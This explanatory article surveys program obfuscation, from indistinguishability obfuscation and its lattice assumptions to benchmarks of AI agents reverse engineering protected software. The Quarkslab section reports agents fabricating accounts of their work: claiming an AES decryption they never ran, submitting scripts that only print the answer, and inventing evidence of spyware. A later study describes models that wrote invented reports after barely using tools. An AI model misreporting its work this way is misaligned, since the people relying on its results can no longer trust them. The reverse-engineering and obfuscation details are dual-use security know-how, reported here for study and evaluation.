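To get useful secrecy out of iO, cryptographers add code to a program that never runs and then bring it to life. The simplest case uses a pseudorandom generator (PRG), a function that stretches a short random string into a longer one that looks random. Suppose it turns 128 bits into 256. Take three versions of a program that have the same length:

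- Plain is the original program with some filler.
- Dormant adds a rule: if PRG(x) = y, open the safe. Here x is the user's input and y is a string of 256 random bits.
- Live has the same rule, but its author picked a secret x* and set y = PRG(x*).

The generator has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, so it can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ strings of 256 bits. A random y is among them with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. So the rule in Dormant almost certainly never fires. If it never fires, Plain and Dormant behave identically, so iO makes their obfuscated versions indistinguishable.

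Dormant and Live differ only in how the author chose y. Telling them apart would require distinguishing the generator's output from random bits, which is infeasible if the generator is secure. So nobody who lacks x* can tell an obfuscated Live from an obfuscated Plain, even though Live opens the safe for anyone who types x*. The proof goes through Dormant because Plain and Live behave differently, so the definition of iO does not apply to them directly.

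The same reasoning lets a dishonest author plant a backdoor, but most of its uses are constructive. Cryptographers often combine it with a puncturable function, a keyed function whose owner can alter the key so that it works on every input but one. In a proof, they can then replace the full key inside an obfuscated program with the altered one without anyone noticing. Shmueli and Zhandry developed a similar tool for permutations, functions that reorder their inputs. They used it to achieve a version of what Diffie and Hellman had proposed almost fifty years earlier.

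### From broken maps to tested assumptions

Garg and colleagues published the first candidate for efficient iO in 2013. They used multilinear maps, which encode numbers. Anyone can add and multiply the encoded numbers a limited number of times and test whether the result is zero, but should learn nothing else. The obfuscated program is a long list of encoded matrices. To run it, the user selects matrices according to the bits of the input, multiplies them and tests the product for zero, which gives one bit of output.

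Apon, Huang and colleagues presented the first working version in *Implementing Cryptographic Program Obfuscation*. In a 2017 benchmark, a program that only checks whether 32 input bits are all 1 took 23.5 minutes to obfuscate. The obfuscated version filled 11.6 gigabytes, though it ran in 77 milliseconds. By the same research's estimate, an obfuscated version of the standard cipher AES would fill 18 petabytes (18 million gigabytes) and take 272 years to run.

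The maps also turned out to be insecure. Their zero test returned a small number that depended on hidden values inside the encoding, so each successful test gave the attacker an equation involving those values. From 2015 on, cryptographers collected enough of these equations to break the maps, and then broke several obfuscators that used them.

In 2020 a construction appeared that needs no multilinear maps. Jain, Lin and Sahai, in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, built it on four problems that cryptographers had already studied for other reasons:

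- LWE, described above.
- Learning parity with noise, a relative of LWE in which most equations are exactly right and a few are completely wrong.
- A very simple pseudorandom generator, in which each output bit depends on only a handful of input bits.
- The decision Diffie-Hellman problem in certain groups, a long-standing basis for encryption.

The three later showed that LWE was unnecessary. A large quantum computer would break the Diffie-Hellman assumption, so the construction protects only against ordinary computers.

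Most constructions of this type use functional encryption, in which a special key for a function f turns an encryption of x into f(x) and reveals nothing else about x. The author publishes a ciphertext that contains the program and an empty input, along with one special key per input bit. Each key turns a ciphertext into two new ones, one with a 0 added to the input and the other with a 1. The user follows the branch that matches their input, and a final key runs the program on that input. For 128-bit inputs the tree has 2¹²⁸ leaves, but each run visits only one of them.

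These schemes are slow because every decryption has to carry out a complete encryption. Buterin puts their running time above λ¹⁰ steps, where λ is the security parameter, usually 100 or 120, and an attack takes about 2^λ steps. At λ = 100 this lower bound is 10²⁰ steps, which a large computer could manage, but it ignores constant factors and the size of the program. In a second post, *Obfuscation (Part II)*, Buterin (2026) says a full calculation gives a running time longer than the lifetime of the universe.

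Jain and Jin explain in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation via Mathematical Proofs of Equivalence* that the known proofs for general iO lose security exponentially in the input length. To compensate, a program's author has to choose larger keys and assume that the underlying problems resist even attackers who can take 2^(nᶜ) steps, for some fixed c between 0 and 1. Cryptographers call this assumption sub-exponential hardness.

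Part of the difficulty lies in the definition of iO, because checking that two programs agree on every input can take exponential time. An assumption is falsifiable if an efficient test can show that an attacker has broken it, and iO is not falsifiable. *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (August 2026) applies a known argument to the quantum setting. It shows that any efficient proof of the usual kind that derived security from a falsifiable assumption would also yield an attack on that assumption.

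### Faster schemes on newer assumptions

Researchers have looked for schemes that rely only on lattices, the geometric structures behind LWE. Such schemes might resist quantum computers and run faster. Buterin describes how other known tools can turn an obfuscator into full iO even if its output is only slightly smaller than a table of all the program's answers.

In *Candidate iO From Homomorphic Encryption Schemes*, Brakerski, Döttling and colleagues proposed a way to obfuscate programs. The program's author encrypts it so that anyone can compute an encrypted table of its answers, then publishes a hint that decrypts the table and is shorter than it. The danger is that the hint may reveal something about the secret key. Wee and Wichs (2021), in *Candidate Obfuscation via Oblivious LWE Sampling*, used the same framework and proved their scheme secure under a new assumption. Hopkins, Jain and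 Lin soon found counterexamples to the assumption as stated, though they did not break the scheme.

Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (December 2025) wrote that every current obfuscation scheme based on lattices needs at least one new assumption outside the standard ones, and that many of these assumptions have already turned out to be false. One of the newer candidates, by Cini and colleagues, relies on a problem called equivocal LWE. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (Murshid, Sarkar and Mandal, 2026) already uses this candidate as a component.

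*Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) describes the scheme closest to an implementation. It replaces the repeated encryptions with matrix multiplication. The program's author publishes a starting vector and two matrices for each input bit, one for 0 and one for 1, so a 128-bit input needs 256 matrices. For each bit, the user multiplies the vector by the matching matrix, and ends up with a masked encoding of the input together with the encrypted program. The user then runs the computation on this encoding. A final published matrix removes the mask from the result, but only if the user ran the computation the author prescribed.

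The mask has to depend on the whole input. Suegami (2025), in *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, shows that otherwise a user could subtract the encoding of one input from that of another, which would cancel the masks, and recover the secret. Each input gets a different mask because every matrix carries its own piece of the secret.

Suegami and colleagues estimate that this makes the step from functional encryption to iO at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster than before. Almost all the running time now goes into decryption, which is still very slow. Buterin calls the total running time "planetary", compared with "galactic" for older schemes, but still infeasible. No one has measured the running time of a complete obfuscated program. The 2025 prototype hid only a built-in key, not a whole program, supported only linear operations and left out the last step that turns the scheme into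 full iO. *Machina iO*, a 2026 roadmap from the Ethereum Foundation research group PSE, set a target of the third quarter of 2026 for a first complete obfuscation with at least 64 input bits, and listed the project as 10% complete.

Diamond iO's security is also less certain. Besides LWE and an idealized hash function, it relies on two newer assumptions. The first, private-coin evasive LWE, is roughly that if certain noisy values look random on their own, they still look random to someone who also has the published matrices. In 2025, researchers found attacks on this assumption using a setup from an earlier scheme that Diamond iO had drawn on. Suegami proposes two changes that block these attacks. The second, all-product LWE, is that the masked values for all possible inputs look random together. The team introduced this assumption and explains why one known attack does not work against it,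 but could not derive it from ordinary LWE.

Other work aims to make obfuscated programs smaller. Jain and Jin avoid the exponential loss of security by promising indistinguishability only for pairs of programs with a short mathematical proof of equivalence. Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*, report that a 2025 scheme achieved a quasilinear blow-up, meaning the obfuscated program's size grows only slightly faster than the original's. They designed complete quantum circuits for the single-use signing keys described above. These keys need a few small programs to be obfuscated, but the team left them unobfuscated because even the quasilinear overhead was too large.

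A few researchers avoid lattices. In *Towards general-purpose program obfuscation via local mixing*, Canetti, Chamon and colleagues propose obfuscating a circuit by making many small random changes that preserve its behavior. A related approach for quantum circuits adds dummy gates and gates that cancel out, but Muraleedharan and colleagues point to a 2025 machine-learning attack on it.

| Scheme | Assumptions | Size or running time | Do the assumptions stand? |
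|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, 2013 | Multilinear maps | 11.6 GB for a check of 32 bits (2017) | No, attacks broke the maps |
| Jain and colleagues, 2020 | The four well-studied problems above | Over λ¹⁰ steps | Yes, except against quantum computers |
| Wee and Wichs, 2021 | LWE and a new sampling assumption | No measurement | Not as first stated, though the scheme is unbroken |
| Suegami and colleagues, 2025 | LWE, evasive LWE, all-product LWE, an ideal hash function | Partial prototype, full version infeasible | Uncertain: attacks on evasive LWE, with proposed fixes |
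| Quasilinear iO, 2025 | LWE-type problems and short proofs of equivalence | Still too large for a small signature program | No known break, but little time for testing |

### What AI found in late 2026

Since October 2026, AI systems have produced several results about the hard problems behind these schemes. Pearl (2026) reported on October 26, in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results*, that OpenAI had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This is the conjecture that the number of steps needed to solve 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with n yes-or-no variables, grows like 2 to a fixed multiple of n.

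The result matters here because breaking the simple generator used by Jain, Lin and Sahai is a problem of the same general kind. The new method does not break their construction, because it is only slightly faster than exponential. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) gives its running time as roughly 2^(n/√log n). For a million variables, the exponent is about 220,000, ignoring constant factors, while sub-exponential hardness with c = ½ requires only that attacks with an exponent of 1,000 fail.

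A document that ChatGPT wrote with a lot of prompting from the cryptographer Nigel Smart applies the same method to structured LWE. The equations in this variant follow a regular pattern, which makes encryption smaller and faster. The attack depends on the earlier result and is not practical at any realistic size.

A stronger attack on structured lattices followed on November 30, when Anthropic published results found by an internal research version of Claude. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers who review such incidents, describes a quantum algorithm that solves some versions of structured LWE in about n^(log n) steps. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the encryption standards now in use this way. But iO needs sub-exponential hardness, and n^(log n) is smaller than 2^(nᶜ) for every constant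 c > 0 once n is large enough, so that assumption is false against quantum computers for the affected versions.

The attack does not work on schemes based on ordinary, unstructured LWE. CIRG reports that Anthropic found no better attacks on mainstream unstructured systems, and that some of its other results strengthen the theory behind them. Diamond iO's proof uses ordinary LWE, but its prototype uses OpenFHE, a library that relies on structured lattices for speed. A quantum-safe version might therefore be slower.

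*An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) reports a joint statement of December 5 in which Anthropic and OpenAI say their researchers have found separate weaknesses, which had prompted a warning from the US National Security Agency. The companies have not published the details, so outsiders cannot judge whether the weaknesses affect iO. As of December 5, no practical break of any encryption in use was publicly known.

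### The distance to a neural network

The 2017 figures for AES allow a rough estimate of what it would take to obfuscate an AI model. A standard circuit for AES has about 37,000 gates. A neural network mostly multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results, and one such step with 8-bit numbers takes about 500 gates. To produce one token (a short word or part of one), a language model with 8 billion weights therefore needs about 8 × 10⁹ × 500 = 4 × 10¹² gates, about 110 million times as many as AES. The table assumes that size and running time grow in proportion to the number of gates, which is generous to the 2017 scheme.

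| Program | Gates | Obfuscated size | Time for one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 37,000 | 18 petabytes | 272 years |
| Recognizer for handwritten digits, 100,000 weights | 50 million | 24,000 petabytes | 370,000 years |
| Language model, 8 billion weights, one token | 4 trillion | 2 billion petabytes | 29 billion years |

Obfuscated this way, the language model would fill about a hundred billion 20-terabyte hard drives, and generating a single token would take about twice the age of the universe. The scheme would have to be about 10¹⁸ times faster to generate one token per second. It would also have to be made secure, because the multilinear maps it uses are broken.

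Buterin hopes researchers will eventually cut the time for a useful obfuscated program to a day on a powerful graphics processor. Even if a program the size of AES took only a day, one token from the language model would take 300,000 years.

In 2013, Garg and colleagues described a shortcut that avoids obfuscating the network itself. The developer encrypts the weights with fully homomorphic encryption, and the user runs the network on the encrypted weights. A small obfuscated program holds the decryption key. It decrypts an answer only if the user supplies a proof that the answer came from the right computation, because otherwise the user could have it decrypt the weights. The program stays about the same size however large the network is. If it had 10 million gates, each answer would take about 73,000 years at the 2017 rate, or 270 days if AES took a day. The user would also need time to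 run the whole network under encryption. Suegami's roadmap puts this kind of program last, and PSE planned to begin work on its proof checker only in the final quarter of 2026.

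## Do the obfuscators in use today withstand AI reverse engineers?

Provably secure obfuscation is too slow to use, so companies protect the software they ship with older methods whose security is unproven. These methods made reverse engineering slow, and therefore expensive when human experts did it, but never impossible. In April 2026, heavy obfuscation still stopped one of the best publicly available AI models, although that model could only read the program, not run it. By the autumn, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved protected programs almost as often as unprotected ones, at about one and a half times the cost.

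### What an obfuscator does to a program

Protection usually starts with stripping the symbols, which removes function names from the binary. Compilers often leave these names in to help with debugging, and someone reading Maria's compiled checker could use a name like `check_password` to find the relevant code. Once the names are gone, the decompiler shows a label like `sub_401130`, made from the function's position in memory.

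Control-flow flattening hides the order in which the parts of a program run. The obfuscator cuts the program into blocks, puts them all inside one loop and uses a number to select the next block:

```
state = 7
while True:
    if   state == 2: print("Wrong password."); break
    elif state == 5: print("Welcome."); break
    elif state == 7: guess = input("Password: "); state = 9
    elif state == 9: state = 5 if guess == password else 2
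```

Block 7 runs first, then block 9, then either 5 or 2, but the layout doesn't show this order. A real program may have thousands of blocks, and its obfuscator calculates the state numbers instead of writing them out.

An opaque predicate is a condition whose result the obfuscator knows in advance but a reader has to work out. For example, x(x + 1) is even for every whole number x, because one of two neighboring whole numbers is always even. An obfuscator can add a test for whether x(x + 1) is even, put the real code in the "yes" branch and fill the "no" branch with plausible code that never runs.

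Mixed Boolean arithmetic replaces simple calculations with combinations of arithmetic and operations on single bits. One of the rules it uses is

x + y = (x XOR y) + 2(x AND y)

In binary, 6 is 110 and 3 is 011. XOR gives a 1 wherever the digits differ, so 6 XOR 3 is 101, or 5. AND gives a 1 wherever both digits are 1, so 6 AND 3 is 010, or 2. The right-hand side is 5 + 2 × 2 = 9, the same as 6 + 3. The rule always works because XOR adds each column without carrying, AND marks the columns that need a carry, and doubling moves each carry one place to the left. An obfuscator can keep applying such rules to the resulting expression until a single addition fills a page.

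Virtualization translates part of the program into instructions for an invented processor and adds an interpreter that runs them. For example, the bytes 1A 00 07 6B might mean "compare character 0 of the guess with 6B", where 6B is the code for the letter k. The decompiler can decompile only instructions for real processors, so it shows the interpreter's code, but the password check looks like data.

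A packer encrypts the program and attaches a short loader that decrypts it in memory when the user starts it. The file itself contains only the loader and what looks like noise. Some packers decrypt one small piece at a time, so that an attacker can't copy the whole program from memory at once.

Packing encourages attackers to run the program under a debugger, a tool that pauses a program and displays its memory. Anti-debugging code tries to detect this. On Linux, only one debugger can attach to a program at a time, so the program can start a helper that tries to attach to it. If the helper fails, the program concludes that a debugger is already attached. The program can also time itself, since repeated pauses slow it down.

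Obfuscators combine these techniques. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) gives the example of bubble sort, a sorting method that fits in a few lines. Flattening, bogus branches and replaced instructions turn its two short loops into a long series of blocks, with state numbers such as 1516223301.

### Why the secret has to come out

An obfuscated program must still give the processor real instructions to carry out. Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) wrote protection software with 44 techniques, and they state in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* that no protection confined to the attacker's machine can keep an analyst from eventually seeing the code that runs there. Quarkslab, a security company that develops software protection, calls a program that contains everything needed to produce its own secrets "broken by design". An attacker can let the program decrypt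 the secret and then read it from memory, so obfuscation can only make the moment of decryption harder to find.

The argument doesn't cover programs that lack a necessary piece, such as the improved version of Maria's checker, which needs the user's password to decrypt the safe code.

Cryptographers have also tried to build programs that use a key without exposing it, even to someone who watches every step. This is called white-box cryptography, and it appeals to streaming services and payment apps, which have to keep keys on their customers' devices. The usual method merges the key into lookup tables. AES combines each input byte x with a key byte k and looks up the result in a fixed public table S. A white-box program instead stores a table of 256 entries, T(x) = S(x XOR k), and never handles k separately. This table alone doesn't hide k, because T(0) equals S(k) and anyone can look up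 S backwards to find k. So designers scramble the output of each table and build the unscrambling into the next one.

The impossibility proof for virtual black-box obfuscation doesn't rule out hiding an AES key, but nobody has proved that any practical white-box design hides one, and such designs have a poor record. Since 2017, the WhibOx contest has invited designers to post the source code of programs with hidden keys, and attackers to extract the keys. Attackers broke all 94 AES programs in 2017, 86% within a day. A few programs survived in 2019. The 2021 contest switched to ECDSA, a widely used signature method, and attackers broke all 97 entries, according to Ledger, a maker of hardware wallets for cryptocurrency.

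Designers and attackers earn points according to how long a program stays unbroken. On the final scoreboards of WhibOx (2024), a team from the company IDEMIA came first among designers with 224.03 points, and a team mostly from BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency, came second with 160.15. On the attackers' scoreboard, the BSI team has 224.03 points and the IDEMIA team has 160.15, which suggests that each team broke the other's best program.

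### Reading a program without running it

Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* (2026) describes a test of Claude Opus 4.6 in April 2026. The target was a short program that scrambles an eight-character password in four rounds and compares the result with eight stored bytes. Every round is reversible, so anyone who understands the scrambling can calculate the password. The team used Tigress, an academic obfuscator, to produce 22 versions of the program. Claude could read each version in the decompiler IDA Pro and write its own scripts, but it was limited to static analysis, meaning it could not run the program. Two runs hung, and Claude found the password in 8 of the other 20.

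| Protection | Solved | Cost of a solution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 1 | $0.43 |
| One transformation | 4 of 6 | $0.47 to $6.00 |
| Two transformations | 3 of 6 | $1.08 to $3.85 |
| Heavy layering | 0 of 7 | None found |

Both failures in the second row involved protection that stores instructions in another form and produces the machine code in memory only while the program runs, so static analysis can't examine it. Claude recognized the mechanism but could not recover the constants it needed.

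One of the heavily layered versions put a virtual machine inside another. Elastic compares it to a Game Boy emulator running inside a PlayStation emulator. Claude worked out the outer machine's instructions, but this used most of its budget.

The team then repeated six of the tasks Claude had solved, with Tigress at its strongest settings, and Claude solved them all again. Breaking flattening combined with mixed Boolean arithmetic cost $6.60 instead of $1.47 and took 35 minutes instead of 8. The cost of a single run depends partly on luck, and for virtualization alone it fell from $6.00 to $5.07.

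Elastic also used Claude to design defenses against Claude's own attacks. After each test, the team read the attacking model's reasoning, found the step that had exposed the program, and had Claude write a countermeasure. The team produced three designs in a week.

The first, Matryoshka Wall, puts the password checker under 100,000 layers of encryption. In the final version, each layer contains part of the key to the next, so an attacker has to remove them in order. The program removes them all in about 55 milliseconds. Claude had to imitate the process in its own, much slower scripts, and reached the project's $10 limit after 56 minutes.

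Double Fond hides the checker in a modified encryption library, where users choose a cipher by number. No cipher has the number −1, but the modified library keeps only the last eight bits of the number. This turns −1 into 255, and entry 255 leads to the hidden code. Claude found the checker in all the earlier versions. In the seventh it noticed only that something was odd, even though the team had told it to look for hidden code. Elastic expects a skilled human with the same tools to need less than five minutes.

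Dispatch Maze scatters 20 fragments of the checker among 3,000 similar functions. Claude solved the first version in under 12 minutes for $2.56, because every function used the same instructions to calculate which function came next, and one search found them all. The second version varied those instructions and added 91 useless steps to the real path. After 46 minutes and $8.83, Claude wrongly returned the eight stored bytes as the password.

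These defenses show how easily a programmer can exploit the weaknesses of a particular model with particular tools. They are much weaker evidence of how a program would hold up against an attacker who can run it, since Matryoshka Wall removes its own layers in a fraction of a second. Elastic expects the defenders' advantage to fade as agents get tools for running code. The static test is still relevant to companies that sort through huge numbers of suspicious files, because even $5 per file would be too much for them.

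### Going around the protection

Quarkslab gave its agents more freedom. In 2026 it asked Claude Opus 4.6, and later Claude Opus 5, to recover hidden strings from programs with flattened control flow, opaque predicates and mixed Boolean arithmetic. The programs were built for a different type of processor than the test computer's, so the agents couldn't run them directly, but they could use emulators, which imitate another processor in software. The agents had 80 minutes. Around the time Quarkslab chose that limit, agents took about 45 minutes on average to recover strings from protected code.

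The agents worked in much the same way each time. They located the encrypted data, found the routine that used it, copied that routine into a Python script and ran it. If the routine was too complicated to copy, they ran it in an emulator. Quarkslab never saw an agent undo a protection. A program with flattened control flow still decrypts its strings correctly, so an agent can recover them without reconstructing the original control flow.

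In one case the shortcut was mathematical. A routine calculated each character of the secret from several tables and a value x, using a long expression of mixed Boolean arithmetic. The agent checked whether the result depended on x and found that it didn't, so the agent could calculate the secret from the tables alone.

Some reports misstated how the agent had found its answer. One agent found a file that listed the solutions, returned them, and described in detail an AES decryption it had never carried out. Others delivered a script that was supposed to emulate the program but only printed the answer. In some of those sessions the agent had done real work by another method, and in others it had taken the string from an earlier, similar task. Quarkslab found no relation between how convincing a report was and whether the agent had done the work it described. A correct answer therefore does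 not show that an agent defeated the protection, because the agent may have got it without analysing the program.

The agents were also easy to mislead. Quarkslab's sensors for debuggers and emulators read files and raise signals much as malware does, and several agents reported finding a spy program, sometimes with invented evidence. Quarkslab describes the work as exploratory and gives no overall success rate, so the work is better evidence of the agents' methods than of their reliability.

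The largest test of whether AI models can turn obfuscated code back into readable code used models that are now old. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?*, from April 2026, tested how well models such as GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 could clean up decompiled functions. Code obfuscated with bogus branches scored 71.0% on a measure of how close its meaning was to the original's, and the version that o1 cleaned up scored 70.3%. By a standard measure of complexity, o1's version was about half as hard to read, but it was no closer to what the original program did.

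### Larger programs, stronger protection

The most demanding test so far is SRE-Bench, which Spence and colleagues released in August 2026 and later revised. Experts spent over 5,000 hours writing 19 programs from scratch, so that they could not be in any model's training data. The programs average about 16,900 lines and include games, file compressors, network software, firmware and harmless imitations of malware. Each program comes with six tasks. For a game, the AI agent has to trigger six undocumented behaviors, and for a compressor, it has to write the missing decompressor.

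The team compiled the programs in various ways to produce 262 versions, and applied its own protection software to about half of them. The software uses ideas from commercial obfuscators, but the team did not test any commercial product. Agents could read, run and debug the programs for up to six hours and 500 steps. The table compares three models' results on protected and unprotected programs.

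| Model | Score out of 6, unprotected | Score out of 6, protected | Cost per point, unprotected | Cost per point, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.83 | 5.73 | $2.15 | $3.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.69 | 2.50 | $6.52 | $22.39 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33 | 0.32 | $6.93 | $105.79 |

Fable 5.1 understood unprotected programs better than GPT-5.6 Sol but achieved almost nothing on the protected versions. Understanding a program and getting at its code therefore seem to be partly separate skills. The five weaker models all scored 0.33 or less on protected programs.

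Astra's results need correcting because its public release often refuses work that looks like hacking. It produced a gradable result on only 181 of the 262 versions, and on none of the games or firmware, so its score leaves out the games, which were the hardest category.

OpenAI and Anthropic also tested their models internally, with safeguards off and no budget limit. Astra solved all six tasks on 88.0% of the versions in a single attempt, and Claude Opus 5.5 on 82.1%. Protection made little difference to Astra, which solved 88.7% of unprotected versions and 86.7% of protected ones, averaged over the eight kinds of protection. It lowered Opus 5.5's rate from 85.2% to 78.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 63.5% to 46.9%.

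A model can fail on a protected program for reasons other than the protection. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 solved about half of both the protected and the unprotected versions. It succeeded on at least 96.9% of the network programs and compressors but on less than 16% of the games and imitation malware, so the programs themselves were what made the task difficult for it.

Stripping symbols, the easiest protection to apply, now works mainly against weaker models. The four weakest models scored at most half as well on stripped programs as on unprotected ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 scored 10–15% lower, and Astra scored the same.

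Spence and colleagues also tried asking AI agents to stop reverse engineering the program, using notices displayed by their protection software. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 recognized in one step that the notices had no effect, and in one setup a notice helped an agent find the protected code. The team now leaves the notices switched off.

### Why the results differ

Taken alone, Elastic's results suggest that layered obfuscation works and Astra's suggest that it doesn't, but the tests differed in several ways at once. *CrackMeBench* (David and Gervais, 2026), from May, provides a useful comparison. It gave agents a full set of tools but only five minutes for each of twelve tiny password and key puzzles, some of which used opaque predicates, anti-debugging, encrypted checks or a miniature virtual machine.

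| Test | Could agents run the program? | Limit | Program | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic, April 2026 | No | $10 | One short password checker | Claude Opus 4.6: 8 of 20 |
| David and Gervais, May 2026 | Yes | 5 minutes, 3 answers | 17 to 54 lines | GPT-5.5: 11 of 12; Claude Opus 4.7: 7; Kimi K2: 5 |
| Quarkslab, 2026 | In an emulator | 80 minutes | Small test programs | Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5: no overall count |
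| Spence and colleagues, public models | Yes | 6 hours, 500 steps | About 16,900 lines | GPT-5.6 Sol: 2.50 of 6 if protected |
| Spence and colleagues, internal runs | Yes | None | About 16,900 lines | GPT-6 Astra: 86.7% solved if protected |

SRE-Bench can separate some of these influences. The model's effect is the clearest, because GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra faced the same protected programs with the same tools and limits. These results also age quickly. On September 1, GPT-5.6 Sol still led the public ranking in Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026), and Astra was not yet listed. Vals AI also noted that the most expensive attempts were mostly on protected programs that the agent never cracked.

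The amount of reasoning a model is allowed can matter almost as much. In OpenAI's internal runs, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 5.8% of all versions in one attempt at medium reasoning effort and 55.8% at maximum effort, where it wrote about eight times as much text. A test that stops a model early may therefore reflect that limit more than the strength of the obfuscation.

Program size has a large effect on the cost of reverse engineering. Spence and colleagues wrote a minimal compressor of about 1,100 lines, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved all eight unprotected versions at an average of 90 cents. With the full-sized compressor, Sol solved seven of eight versions, at a cost of $31.45 per version. The team also changed about 200 lines of a well-known public compressor, and Sol solved every version for around $2, presumably because its training data included most of the code. Obfuscating open-source software may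 therefore hide less than a company expects.

The tools available to the agent matter most for packing and for code that appears only at run time, because running the program undoes both. Elastic's test did not let the agent run the program, while Quarkslab's agents ran it whenever reading the code became tedious. For a company that hands its program to customers, the realistic tests are those that let the agent run the program.

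### Four attempts and no answer key

With four attempts at each version, Astra solved 99.2% of SRE-Bench at least once, and Opus 5.5 solved 98.1%. These rates don't measure whether a user would know which of the four attempts to trust. Astra solved 191 versions in all four attempts and two in none. On the other 69, some attempts were right and others were wrong, and only the benchmark's private grader could tell them apart. Spence and colleagues did not test whether Astra could pick a correct attempt.

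How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who wants a password can type it in and see whether the program accepts it, so three wrong answers do little harm. Someone who has written a decompressor can compress a few files and check that they come back unchanged. But an attacker who wants to find every hidden behavior in a program, or remove all traces of a piece of malware, can't tell from the program when the work is complete. Astra's results fit this pattern. In single attempts it solved 98–100% of the compressors, depending on the programming language, but only 36–91% of the games, whose hidden behaviors give no sign that they are there. The games may also be harder for other reasons.

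### Against human experts

*Decompiling the Synergy*, by Basque, Doria and colleagues, provides a baseline for human skill. They watched 24 experts and 24 novices work on two small programs, a file manager with encryption and a server with its own network protocol. Help from the AI models of 2024 and 2025 nearly doubled the rate at which novices understood the programs, while experts gained little.

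Doria, De Rosa and colleagues gave the same two programs to nine AI models working alone (*Humans vs. Machines*, October 2026). Like the humans, the models could use IDA Pro but could not run the programs. The models were compared with the ten people who had gained the most understanding per minute on each program. Those people scored 6.7 out of 7 on the network server and 5.5 on the file manager. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 scored between 6.6 and 6.8 on the server and between 6.0 and 6.2 on the file manager. These results statistically ruled out that the three models were more than one point worse than the human group. The three models took about 11 minutes per program, while the human group took 75 minutes for the server and 47 for the file manager.

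The other six models did much worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2.2 and 3.2, and two open models got no points on the server. In some of the failed runs, the model used the tools only once or twice, then wrote a complete but invented report.

The study did not test obfuscation, and the approach that worked for its agents may not carry over to large programs. The successful agents read widely, kept everything in their working memory and rarely went back, whereas humans repeatedly returned to the same functions. Doria and colleagues checked 4,000 real programs and found that between 1.9% and 39.1% were too large to fit into a working memory of a million tokens after decompilation, depending on the type of software. Obfuscation that makes code longer pushes more programs over that limit.

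### Real programs, rebuilt

Agents have started to rebuild commercial software outside the laboratory. *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Intezer had agents reconstruct the source code of Slack, Apple's file manager Finder and a backdoor from the TinyTurla family. The rebuilt Slack worked well enough for the team to add automatic text completion. Slack's server can't be downloaded, so the agents wrote a replacement using Slack's documentation and the real app's network traffic.

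The backdoor was the hardest of the three, and the only one with detailed figures. GPT-5.6 Sol led the work with support from Kimi K3, and together they produced about 3,100 lines of code. A comparison tool matched 1,034 of the original's 1,041 functions and rated the two binaries 92.8% similar. That score measures how similarly the programs are built, so Intezer checked separately that the functions behaved alike. Finder still has gaps, and Intezer did not publish the time or cost of any of the three. It advises software companies to use obfuscation, which it says will "raise the bar" for agents.

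AI reverse engineering has progressed furthest on video games. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* reports that projects to recover the source code of GoldenEye 007, Super Smash Bros. Melee and Halo reached major milestones in autumn 2026, and that one developer used 17 agents to rebuild a playable version of a 2009 Call of Duty game. Many of these projects aim for source code that compiles to exactly the same bytes as the original. An agent can compile its attempt, compare the bytes and try again for hours without supervision, whereas Astra had no such way to check its answers in the SRE-Bench games. Volunteers had already spent five or six years on several of the projects, and the agents mainly finished the last part.

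Obfuscation would prevent this check, because readable source code won't compile to the bytes of an obfuscated program unless the attacker also has the obfuscator and knows the random choices it made. The attacker could still compare how the two programs behave, as Intezer did.

### Tying the secret to something the attacker lacks

Since the agents go around protections, defenders try to make the detour useless. Quarkslab's aim is for the secret to depend on something that the attacker's machine cannot reproduce, and for a failed attempt to look like a success. It starts with the way a program reacts to an emulator. The obvious design checks for one and stops:

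```
if (is_emulated()) return 0;
```

An attacker who finds this line can delete it. Quarkslab recommends feeding the result of the check into the decryption key instead:

```
key ^= is_emulated() << k;
```

On an ordinary device the check returns 0 and leaves the key unchanged. In an emulator it returns 1, which flips one bit of the key, so the decryption goes wrong without any visible test. Ideally the program then prints a plausible wrong answer. Maria's checker might show the code 4093 instead of 7731, and a thief would discover the mistake only when the code failed to open the safe. This trick could work well against Quarkslab's agents, because they readily accepted plausible answers.

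Spence and colleagues built their protection on the same principle, which they call "fold, don't branch". Their system encrypts each page of the program, a small block of memory, with a separate key that depends on the results of the anti-debugging checks and on a checksum of the code in memory. Debuggers usually pause a program by overwriting one of its instructions, which changes the checksum, so the next page decrypts to nonsense.

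This still leaves everything on the attacker's machine. An attacker who recognizes `is_emulated()` knows that it returns 0 on a genuine device and can put in the 0 by hand. Half of the protected versions in SRE-Bench therefore contain no key and fetch one from a license server each time they start. In the internal runs, this gave no extra protection against Astra, which solved 87.1% of those versions in one attempt and 86.3% of the versions with the key in the file. The agent had permission to run the program, so the server sent the key, which was then in the agent's memory. A license server does shut out people without a license, and it lets the owner cut off a customer later.

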